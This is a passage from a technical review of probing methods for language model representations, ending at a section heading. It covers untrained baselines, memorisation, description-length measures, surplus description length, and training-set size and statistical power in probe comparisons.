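Context matters more for supertags. The language model's word vectors scored only 67.5% with 1% of the data, while its best layer scored 83.9%, so most of its lead over the untrained network came from what it had computed about the sentence. Some of the 1,327 supertags were probably missing from the smallest sample, and a probe can't learn to predict a label that isn't in its training data. That may be one reason even the language model lost 9 points on this task but only 2 on part of speech.

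### Does the probe memorise word patterns?

Zhang and Bowman proposed that the untrained network does well because its hidden state contains the identities of neighbouring words. The probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words, but this helps only if its training set has enough labelled sentences to cover many combinations.

Their results for the untrained network's separate layers fit that explanation. When the probe was trained on all the data, the first recurrent layer scored 93.8% on part of speech, compared with about 90% for the word vectors below it. With 1% of the data, the recurrent layer scored 74.5% and the word vectors 79.5%. The recurrent layer mixes the current word with its neighbours, which helped when the probe had enough examples to learn to interpret the mixtures and lowered accuracy when it didn't.

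To test the idea, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a hidden state. Given the state for "NLP" in "I love NLP", for instance, the probe might have to predict "I". They used about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. The untrained networks did better on this task than every trained one.

This result shows that the information needed for memorisation was available, but not that the tagging probe used it. Critics had found the same gap between decodable and used information in studies of the networks themselves. The test also left out the most common words, such as "the", which are strong clues to the tags of the words beside them. A more direct test would check whether the untrained network's accuracy falls sharply on combinations of words absent from the probe's training set.

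Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, ran a test of this kind for single words. They removed test items that a probe could get right by remembering a word and its only tag in the training data. By their count, these were 97% of the items in the collection that Zhang and Bowman had used for part of speech. On the remaining items, a multilayer perceptron scored 84.3% with BERT and 48.8% with an untrained BERT. Removing the easy items lowered the first score by 13% of its original value and the second by 41%.

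Probes on untrained networks seem to rely heavily on memorised words, at least for part of speech. But remembering one tag per word can't explain all of Zhang and Bowman's results. When trained on all the data, the probe on their untrained LSTM scored 85.4% on supertags, nearly 14 points above the baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The probe must have used some information about the context, plausibly by memorising combinations of neighbouring words. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks later measured memorisation more directly.

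Zhang and Bowman also found that trained networks were worse than untrained ones at predicting neighbouring words but better at tagging. They concluded that the trained networks must capture syntactic features beyond the identities of nearby words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) questioned that step in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, after running the neighbour test on BERT and on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Given BERT's vector for a word, their probe had to pick a neighbouring word from a vocabulary of 8,282. It was right 62.3% of the time for the next word and 51.2% for the previous one. With vectors from BERT's input layer, which don't yet depend on context, it was right about 12% of the time. Trained networks can therefore hold a lot of information about neighbouring words too.

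They proposed a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that beating an untrained network doesn't refute it, because the trained network might store the context in a more useful form. A probe that confuses "walked" with "walks" fails the neighbour test but would lose little accuracy on many tagging tasks.

*Spying on your neighbors* (2020) tested how well probes could recover particular nouns from BERT, GPT and ELMo vectors for other words in the sentence. The results suggest that the vectors encode relevant features of the surrounding words more strongly than their exact identities, although a stronger probe might have recovered more. This partly supports Zhang and Bowman, since encoding words this way involves some useful analysis. But encoding features of individual neighbours, such as being a plural noun, falls far short of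 parsing the sentence, and the test doesn't show how close to a parse a trained network gets.

### Untrained speech models

The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on their architecture and on the probe's input. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared three trained speech models with their untrained versions: a transformer that recognised speech, a recurrent network that did the same, and a recurrent network that matched spoken captions to images.

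A local probe predicted which phoneme was being spoken from the activations at a single moment, while a global probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in an utterance from activations pooled over its whole length. For the recurrent networks, the local probe's scores were similar before and after the networks were trained, but the global probe's scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onwards. Chrupała and colleagues remark that they would have concluded from the local probe alone that training had little effect on how these networks encode phonemes.

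They think the difference comes from how recurrent networks pass information along. Even with random weights, each recurrent layer combines the current sound with the sounds just before it, which can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to separate. Pooling hides this because the random vectors average to around zero. An untrained transformer mixes every moment of the recording together in its first layer, and its scores on the local probe did not improve with depth.

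Untrained transformers may therefore be an easier baseline to beat than untrained LSTMs. The text results also suggest this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's figures imply that their multilayer perceptron scored about 83% on the full part-of-speech test with an untrained BERT, well below the 93.8% of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. However, the two experiments used different probe settings and word vectors, which may explain part of the difference.

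Chrupała and colleagues did not vary the amount of probing data, but their results show why it matters that none of the earlier phoneme-probing studies they discuss had reported scores for an untrained version of the model. They recommend always including this baseline, and warn against relying on a single method of analysis.

### Recent comparisons across training-set sizes

Researchers have since varied the probe's training set to compare ways of reading the same network. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. If these features match real concepts, a probe should need fewer examples to find the right one.

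They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task they trained probes at up to 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. A simulated practitioner then chose the method with the best validation score, either from five ordinary methods or from those five plus the sparse-autoencoder probes. The practitioner sometimes chose the sparse-autoencoder probes, but adding them didn't raise the average test score at any size, including the smallest.

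This result doesn't contradict Zhang and Bowman's, because Kantamneni and colleagues compared probing methods on the same information from a single trained model and didn't include an untrained network. Their experiment shows that a method designed for small samples won't necessarily do better on them.

Ghorbani's more recent study of animation, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), found both patterns. It examined models that turn random noise into human movement step by step, estimating the finished movement at each step. Ghorbani asked whether the models' layers reveal more about the physics of the final movement than these estimates do.

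With only 25 training prompts, the best way to predict the figure's balance was to calculate it directly from the estimate, which requires no training. With 50 or more, a probe trained on the estimate beat one trained on the layer. A small pilot study had suggested the opposite, which Ghorbani attributes to a lack of training data. For the speed at which jumping figures fall, the probe on the layer did better at every training set size in one model. In another model, adding the layer to the estimate helped only slightly until the probe had the full training set.

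### Why a smaller probing set isn't automatically fairer

A smaller training set gives the probe less opportunity to memorise, and in Zhang and Bowman's results the untrained network then scores as badly as one might expect. But it also changes what the experiment measures. The untrained LSTM's representations held the same information whether the probe reached 79.5% or 93.8%, so the lower score reflects how quickly the probe could learn more than how much information the representations held.

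Kunz and Kuhlmann show how misleading this can be. They probed BERT for syntactic dependencies, using training sets of 64 to 4,096 examples. One task was to name the relation between two words, and the other was to decide whether one word depended directly on the other. They compared BERT's sixth layer, its best for these tasks, with its input layer.

The input layer was ahead of the sixth layer with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second. If small samples favoured the representation with the most accessible syntax, the sixth layer's lead should have grown as the sample shrank. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the input layer makes individual words easier to recognise, so a probe can quickly learn simple cues such as the link between "the" and a noun. They also found large variation between runs in the most restricted settings.

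These experiments used less data than Zhang and Bowman's smallest sample of roughly 9,500 labelled words. There is no obvious training-set size at which a probe stops learning the task and only reads out what the network has encoded. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for a theoretical lower limit on the number of examples needed to learn a task but found only rules of thumb. They expect the right number to vary with the task and its number of labels.

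Vector length can also distort small-sample results. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers and its higher layers have 1,024. With the original vectors, the first higher layer did better at every sample size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. The doubled vectors beat that layer with up to 2,048 training examples, though their final accuracy hardly changed (72.9% compared with 72.7%). One probable explanation is that training adjusted the weights on both copies at once, so the probe learned faster.

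A probe with a large training set can learn the task itself, while a small set favors representations that the probe can learn from quickly, for reasons that may be unrelated to the property under study. If the networks rank differently with large and small sets, neither score alone is enough to tell which network encodes the property better.

Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting a probe's accuracy at several training set sizes to gauge how easily it learns the task, and analysing its errors closely. Whitney and colleagues propose measures that summarise the whole curve. Choosing a size for a particular comparison is a separate statistical problem, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) provides a method for it.

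## Is a whole learning curve a fairer measure than one accuracy score?

If the ranking of two representations depends on the size of the probe's training set, researchers can score the probe at many sizes instead of choosing one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed adding up the probe's losses as its training set grows. The total is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This description length distinguished real tags from random ones in cases where accuracy did not. But its ranking of two representations can still change with the size of the dataset, a problem that Whitney and colleagues tried to fix later that year.

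### Sending the labels in blocks

Suppose a sender has the representations of many words and their part-of-speech tags, while a receiver has only the representations. With $K$ possible tags and no other knowledge, sending each tag takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If both sides have the same trained probe, a tag that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total number of bits is the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over all the tags.

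The difficulty is that the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights would cost bits too. The online code (also called the prequential code) gets around this. Both sides agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of tags at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second block. They train another probe on the first two blocks, use it for the third, and continue until the receiver has every tag. The length of the code is

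$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j\mid \mathbf{h}_j),$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after $i$ blocks, $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the probe trained on those labels, and $z_j$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are the $j$-th label and its representation. Nobody has to transmit anything, because the losses alone determine the length. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, which required ten probes.

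In an invented example with two possible labels, a probe on representation A has losses of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 nats per label after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and a probe on representation B has losses of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.30. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Encoding each of the first ten labels takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

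| Labels | Training examples for the probe | Cost with A (nats) | Cost with B (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 10 | none | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 | 90 × 0.60 = 54.0 | 90 × 0.69 = 62.1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 100 | 900 × 0.50 = 450.0 | 900 × 0.60 = 540.0 |
| Total after 1,000 | | 510.9 | 609.0 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 × 0.45 = 4,050.0 | 9,000 × 0.30 = 2,700.0 |
| Total after 10,000 | | 4,560.9 | 3,309.0 |

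After 1,000 labels, A's code is 98 nats shorter than B's, although a probe trained on all 1,000 does better with B. Each further label adds 0.15 nats less to B's code than to A's, so B's code becomes the shorter one after about 650 more. Code length therefore reflects a change in the probe's performance later than the loss itself does, because it still includes the nats added by early mistakes.

The variational code does send the probe, in effect. Its length is

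$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{j}\log_2 p_\theta(z_j\mid\mathbf{h}_j),$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training has moved the weights from $\alpha$, and the second is the expected cost of the labels. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can stay vague, which makes it cheap to send. Voita and Titov used a version that also removes unneeded neurons from the probe, so they could see how large a probe each task required. The online code is easier to implement because it works with an ordinary probe.

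Both codes account for how hard the property is to learn, which mutual information leaves out, so description length is one way to measure how easy a property is to extract. A short description length is not evidence that the network uses the property.

### How much should the early examples count?

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama and colleagues used the online code on language models before Voita and Titov did. They trained the models on whole tasks and used the code to measure how quickly the models learned. One task was SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Training BERT on other labelled tasks first raised its final F1 score on SQuAD only from 86.5 to 87.1, but shortened the code from 102.4 to 31.7 kbits (thousands of bits).

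A major reason is that some of those other tasks were also question answering. BERT already scored 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD examples, so the sender could skip the long uniform code for the first block of 10,000. Yogatama and colleagues also warn that a poor start may be hard to make up for in code length, a problem called the catch-up phenomenon.

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) kept the language models' representations fixed and trained only a small output network, on between 62 and about 4,000 examples. They summarised each learning curve by its highest accuracy and by a weighted average of all its accuracies, with the most weight on the smallest training sets.

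In one of Talmor and colleagues' tasks, a model had to say whether a person of one age was younger or older than a person of another. RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT both reached 100% accuracy, but their weighted averages were 98 and 82. Before any training on the task, RoBERTa was right 98% of the time and BERT 70%. Talmor and colleagues then deleted nearly everything except the two ages from the sentences. This lowered RoBERTa's weighted average by 51 points and BERT's by 15, which suggests that BERT had learned part of the task from the training examples.

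The two kinds of summary emphasise opposite ends of the learning curve. The oLMpics score gives most weight to small training sets, whereas an online code weights each probe by the number of labels it encodes. In the invented example, the last probe encodes 9,000 of the 10,000 labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments, it trained on half the data and encoded the other half. So a description length from a large dataset depends mostly on how well the probe does with many examples, even though it covers the whole curve. No weighting is neutral, and the right one depends on whether the researcher cares more about what the probe can learn from a few examples or from many.

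### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested their method with a control task from Hewitt and Liang, in which each word gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it in every context. They probed the three layers of ELMo for the real and random tags of about 950,000 words. Layer 0 holds word vectors that don't depend on context. With 45 tags, a uniform code would need over 5,000 kbits.

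| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long. The variational code gave a similar result, with 163 kbits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Voita and Titov conclude that description length, not accuracy, is correct here.

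Accuracy correctly shows that random tags are more decodable than real tags from layer 0 once the probe has enough examples. A random tag depends only on the word, so the word vector contains everything the probe needs. A real tag often depends on context, since "walk" can be a noun or a verb, and layer 0 has no context. But accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn to reach its score, which is the better quantity for judging whether the representation itself organises words by tag.

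The size of the pruned probes supports this interpretation. Each began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. On ELMo's layer 1, the variational method left 55 and 35 neurons in these hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The probe evidently needed many more rules to reproduce random tags.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 neurons. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. They describe their results as stable across settings. This holds for the real tags, whose online code on layer 0 stayed between 163 and 173 kbits, but the code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the probe.

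Random seeds affected accuracy more than description length. ELMo's layer 1 beat layer 2 by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed but lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another. These gaps are roughly 100 and 60 of the 56,684 words in the test set. Across five seeds, the layers' description lengths stayed clearly separated, and layer 1's was always the shortest.

### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Zhang and Bowman had to shrink the probe's training set to get a large difference between trained and untrained networks, but Voita and Titov kept theirs at full size. On part-of-speech tags, the probe on layer 1 scored 97.8% with the trained ELMo and 95.7% with the random one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kbits. The online code for word vectors alone was 462 kbits.

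The difference in code length looks much larger than the two-point difference in accuracy, partly because of how the results are presented. The accuracies correspond to error rates of 2.2% and 4.3%, so the random network made nearly twice as many errors, while its code was only about 1.5 times as long. When accuracies are close to 100%, comparing error rates can make a difference easier to see than comparing accuracies does.

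The experiment covered six further tasks, and the two codes mostly agreed. They disagreed, for example, about coreference on layer 2, where the variational code was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kbits compared with 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kbits compared with 65). The two codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently for named entities and for relations between nouns, though the differences were small. The general agreement surprised Voita and Titov because Blier and Ollivier had reported in 2018 that the variational code worked very poorly on images. They suggest that the particular variational method may explain the earlier result.

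### The ranking still depends on the dataset

In the invented example, the choice between A and B depended on whether the dataset had 1,000 labels or 10,000. Whitney and colleagues show that dataset size can change the choice whether it is based on accuracy or description length. They plot the probe's loss on new data against the number of its training examples. A single score is the height of this curve at one point, and a description length is the area under it up to the end of the dataset, so adding data changes both. Mutual information corresponds to the height at an infinite number of examples, so it doesn't depend on dataset size, but it also doesn't reflect how hard the property is to learn.

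They use parity to illustrate the problem. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and its label is 1 if the sum of certain bits is odd. The probe has to learn which bits count. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that matches the label, say, 90% of the time.

A probe given the single bit reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately, but more data cannot improve it. With the raw string, each labelled example is a linear equation about which bits count, and $d$ independent equations determine the answer exactly. If $d$ is 20, a probe given the raw string is still close to guessing after ten examples, but 30 random examples let it solve the task with probability above 99.9%. The single bit therefore scores better on both accuracy and description length when there are far fewer than $d$ examples, and the raw string scores better when there are far more. This reversal assumes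 that the probe can solve systems of equations. Hermann and Lampinen's probes failed to combine inputs in this way, so with an ordinary neural probe the raw string might never catch up.

Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal when they repeated the ELMo experiment with different amounts of data. All code lengths in the table are in nats.

| ELMo layer | Loss at 461 examples | Code length at 461 | Loss at 474,838 examples | Code length at 474,838 |
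|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code in the small dataset and the longest in the large one. This fits Kunz and Kuhlmann's finding that BERT's input layer did best when the probe had few examples. Whitney and colleagues write that the best choice of representation changes with dataset size under both measures, but layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes here, though by only 0.01 in the small dataset.

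Their results on handwritten digits are clearer. With 60 images, both the loss and the code length favoured a compressed vector of eight numbers, from a network trained to reproduce the digits. With 31,936 images, both favoured features from a network that had learned to classify photographs.

### Setting a target first

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what counts as solving the task, then measure what it takes to get there. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ examples, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest loss that the researcher will accept. The surplus description length is

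$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\bigr),$$

which is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is simply the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to the target:

$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{\,n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

If more data never makes the probe worse, both quantities stop changing once the curve reaches the target. An ordinary description length keeps growing as long as any loss remains.

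If the curve hasn't reached the target by the end of the dataset, the software returns a lower bound. With a target of 0.1 nats and 461 examples, it returned lower bounds for all three ELMo layers and gave each a sample complexity of "more than 461". With 474,838 examples, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still had only a lower bound of 40,883. The sample complexities were 237,967 for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, but these are the first sizes tested at which the loss met the target, so the true thresholds may be lower.

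When there is too little data, the surplus can only be given as a lower bound. This is an advantage over accuracy and description length, which always produce a ranking, because it prevents the mistake of preferring layer 0 on the evidence of 461 words. But even with a lot of data, a lower bound may not settle the comparison. In the digit experiment, the raw pixels had a surplus of 1,837 nats and the compressed vectors had one of more than 1,705, so the surplus alone doesn't show which is better.

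Whitney and colleagues also use a looser rule in their experiments than in their theory for deciding that a curve has reached its target. They prove that their estimate is reliable if the measured loss is at most half of $\varepsilon$, which leaves room for sampling error, but in the experiments they accept any loss below $\varepsilon$. The losses of 0.08 and 0.09 for ELMo's upper layers are below $\varepsilon$ but above half of it.

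### Who chooses the target and the probe?

Changing the target can reverse the ranking of A and B. In the invented example, suppose a researcher has tested the probes with up to 1,000 examples. With a target of 0.55 nats, A needs 100 examples and has a surplus of about 6 nats, while B needs 1,000 and has a surplus of 59. With a target of 0.40, B still needs 1,000 examples and has a surplus of 209 nats, but A hasn't reached the target.

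An engineer can often justify a target by the system's purpose. Whitney and colleagues' example is an object detector that only has to be right in 80% of video frames. For research, they recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target, in a benchmark that also fixes the probing algorithm. This guarantees the target is attainable and lets different teams compare results, but it doesn't give the target any linguistic meaning. A loss of 0.1 nats means the probe typically gives the correct tag a probability of about 90%. There is no obvious reason to say a layer encodes parts of speech at that level but not at a probability of 80%, a target that layer 0 would also have met.

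The probe matters just as much, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. A representation scores better on all these measures when the probe learns faster, even if the reason is irrelevant. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probe learned faster when they joined each ELMo word vector to a copy of itself. This duplication adds no information, but it would probably also shorten the description length and reduce the sample complexity.

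One response is to use several probes at once. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) combines the predictions of different probes as the data arrive, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. A linear probe might encode the early labels until a larger one has enough examples to take over, which reduces the catch-up problem. When Li and colleagues tested the method on image networks, they found that the accuracy rankings changed with the probe. They also proved that the extra code length from having to find the best sequence of probes grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, though under assumptions that neural networks don't meet. Researchers still have to choose which probes to include, but the result no longer depends on a single architecture.

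### Which measures did later studies adopt?

Voita and Titov's method is still in use. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted the online code because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on the probes' settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used it to study how models of word formation encode features of speech sounds. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describe probes of this kind.

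These studies don't all define compression the same way. The subphoneme study follows Voita and Titov in dividing the uniform code's length by the online code's length, so higher is better. The gender study uses the inverse ratio, so lower is better. The subphoneme study calls its ratio a strictly relative metric, which is a useful caution because no particular value marks a property as encoded. Description lengths also have sampling error, and *On the data requirements of probing* derives bounds on it for both codes.

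Whitney and colleagues' two measures seem to have had less influence on probing itself. The clearest successor to the surplus description length comes from research on fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already had or teaches it a new one. They start from the online code length and subtract the loss that the final model would have on the same number of new examples:

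$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

with both terms in the same units. For the invented example at 1,000 labels, this gives 511 − 450 = 61 nats for A and 609 − 300 = 309 for B, so the probe on B learned more from the labels. Voita and Titov had used almost the same subtraction to estimate the cost of the probe within an online code.

Donoway and colleagues present their measure as more practical than the surplus description length, which they say requires effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the lowest achievable loss. Only the basic definition requires knowing that loss, since Whitney and colleagues had already replaced it with a chosen target. The new measure needs no target, but it depends on dataset size, which the target was meant to prevent. In the invented example, A's excess was only about 11 nats at 100 labels, less than a fifth of its value at 1,000.

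## How many labelled examples does a comparison of two models need?

Two probes that differ by two percentage points in accuracy can be hard to tell apart with 500 test examples but fairly easy with 2,000. It is harder to say how many training examples are needed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues proposed a formula in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), but a counting error undermines its guarantee. Their experiments on how reliably a test detects a difference don't depend on the formula.

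The common probing datasets that Zhu and colleagues surveyed ranged from a few hundred examples to over 100,000. One collection for part-of-speech tagging has about 70,000 training words for English but 3,000 for Marathi, which has another 448 for testing. Labelling is expensive, and nobody had a quantitative method for deciding how many labelled examples were enough.

### From a pilot study to a recommended size

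The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two set-ups that share a probing task and differ in either the network or the probe.
2. Label a small pilot dataset and measure the accuracy of both, $R_1$ and $R_2$.
3. Take half the difference, $|R_1-R_2|/2$, as the largest acceptable error.
4. Calculate how many training examples keep the error below that limit.
5. Add validation and test sets, each a quarter of the size of the training set in their experiments.

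The "error" is the difference in accuracy between a trained probe and the best possible probe of the same kind. Suppose the probes for two models score 80% and 76%. If each is within two points of its best possible accuracy, more training data can't reverse their order.

Step 4 uses a generalization bound, a theorem that limits this gap. If there are $|\mathcal{F}|$ possible probes and $n$ training examples, then with probability of at least $1-\delta$ the error is no larger than

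$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of possible probes matters because a larger set is more likely to contain a poor one that fits the training data by luck. Zhu and colleagues set $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$, which makes the guarantee extremely unlikely to fail.

Even with a correct count, the result depends heavily on the pilot, because halving the difference measured there quadruples $n$. In a comparison of BERT with averaged GloVe vectors on tense, the recommended training size was 158,315 after one pilot and 4,600,037 after a larger one, which happened to show a difference of only 0.9 points. The difference may also change as the training set grows, or even reverse, as it did in the earlier learning curves. The guarantee then no longer applies to the difference the researcher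 started with.

### Power and McNemar's test

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a paper on a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, notes that power analysis was standard in fields such as psychology but rare in language processing.

McNemar's test suits probes because both can label the same test examples. It uses only the examples on which exactly one probe is right. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which two models have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, on 90% of examples, and differ by two points in accuracy. Applied to two probes and 500 test examples, their percentages give these expected counts:

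| | Probe B right | Probe B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe A right | 300 | 20 |
| Probe A wrong | 30 | 150 |

Probe A is right on 320 examples (64%) and probe B on 330 (66%). The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-20)^2}{30+20} = 2,$$

which is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With 2,000 examples in the same proportions, the counts are four times as large and the statistic is 8.

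Real counts vary by chance, so Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They draw many artificial test sets with these probabilities, run the test on each, and record how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. The power is about 0.25 with 500 examples and nearly 0.8 with 2,000. The significant differences found with 500 examples would also be, on average, 1.9 times the true difference. But if the two models had the same outcome on 97.5% of examples, 500 would be enough.

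### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues used four tasks from SentEval, a collection that includes the tasks of Conneau and colleagues. They predicted a sentence's tense and its length, and detected whether two words or two clauses had been swapped. They took representations from four encoders:

- a multilingual BERT
- SBERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors
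- averaged GloVe vectors
- InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors as its input

The probes were logistic regressions or small multilayer perceptrons. The training sets for the two-class tasks had 256 to 65,536 examples. The researchers trained each probe with five random seeds, then repeatedly sampled from the test results and counted how often McNemar's test was significant.

They first compared ordinary representations with copies that had added random noise. For GloVe vectors on the tense task, 1,024 test examples gave a power of 0.8 when the noise had a variance of 0.1. With a variance of 0.03, the same power required up to 16,384 test examples.

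They then compared encoders and probes. They had trained the "corrupted" BERT in the table for 200 steps on sentences with scrambled words.

| Comparison | Task | Training size by which power reached 0.8 | Recommended training sizes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT and corrupted BERT | Swapped words | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| BERT and InferSent | Sentence length | 3,072 | 10,285 to 95,156 |
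| BERT and InferSent | Swapped clauses | 4,096 | 100,153 to 1,128,961 |
| Logistic regression and perceptron, both on BERT | Sentence length | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Logistic regression and perceptron, both on BERT | Swapped words | Not reached at 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

They conclude that the recommended sizes always give enough power, except in the last comparison, which they treat as having no real difference to find. This is weak support for the formula, because any sufficiently large number would have passed. Every recommendation in the first five rows is at least three times the size that was already adequate, and one is about 280 times as large. The figures in the fifth row are also only about a quarter of what the formula gives, apparently because they entered the full difference instead of half of it.

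The last comparison is puzzling. The average difference of 1.3 points on 16,384 test examples amounts to about 213 examples. If exactly one of the two probes was right on 10% of the test set, McNemar's statistic would be about 28, far above the threshold for significance. Perhaps a few failed training runs produced most of the average difference, or the simulations drew samples much smaller than the full test set. In either case, a test that finds no difference is not good evidence that two probes perform equally well.

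### The number of possible probes

To use the formula, Zhu and colleagues had to count the possible logistic regressions. A probe on vectors of $D$ numbers has $D+1$ weights, and a computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can give it $2^{32}$ different values. They put the number of possible probes at

$$|\mathcal{F}| = 2^{32}\times(D+1).$$

But the choices for separate weights multiply. Two weights with ten possible values each allow 100 combinations, not 20. The correct count is

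$$|\mathcal{F}| = \left(2^{32}\right)^{D+1} = 2^{32(D+1)}.$$

The published count is nearly the same for small and large probes, which is one sign of the problem. The perceptron has 15,401 weights and the logistic regression on BERT has 769, yet by this count the perceptron needs only about 6% more training data.

For InferSent, $D$ is 4,096. The paper gives an error of at most 0.039 with 65,536 training examples, and gives about 40,000 as the number of examples needed for an error of 0.05. The corrected figures below don't appear in the paper, but come from putting the correct count into the same formula.

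| InferSent, $\delta = 10^{-8}$ | Published count | Correct count |
|---|---:|---:|
| $\ln(2\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\delta)$ | 49.6 | 90,893 |
| Largest error with 65,536 examples | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Examples for an error of 0.05 | about 40,000 | about 73 million |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1.67 is uninformative. With the correct count, every recommendation for a logistic regression on BERT's 768-number vectors becomes about 356 times larger. The smallest recommendation in the first row of the earlier table rises from 17,331 to about 6.2 million, but the task has only 120,000 sentences.

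*On the data requirements of probing* appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL's 2022 meeting. Its ACL Anthology entry lists no correction, and Zhu (2022) mentions none in an online summary.

A probe on InferSent may need far fewer than 73 million examples, because the bound gives a number that is enough for any distribution of data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) also shows that the number of possible classifiers is a poor measure of how much data they need. For example, a classifier might label a number according to whether it lies below some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but if one of them is perfect, about 380 examples are enough for an error of 0.05 with the same $\delta$.

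A better measure of a probe's flexibility would give a smaller number, but probably not one close to 40,000. Requirements of this kind generally grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Jones's derivation for linear regression, which also restricts each weight to a finite set of values, gives a requirement that grows in proportion to $d\log d$ for $d$ weights. The requirement in the published count grows only with $\log(D+1)$.

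### Why the power results still hold

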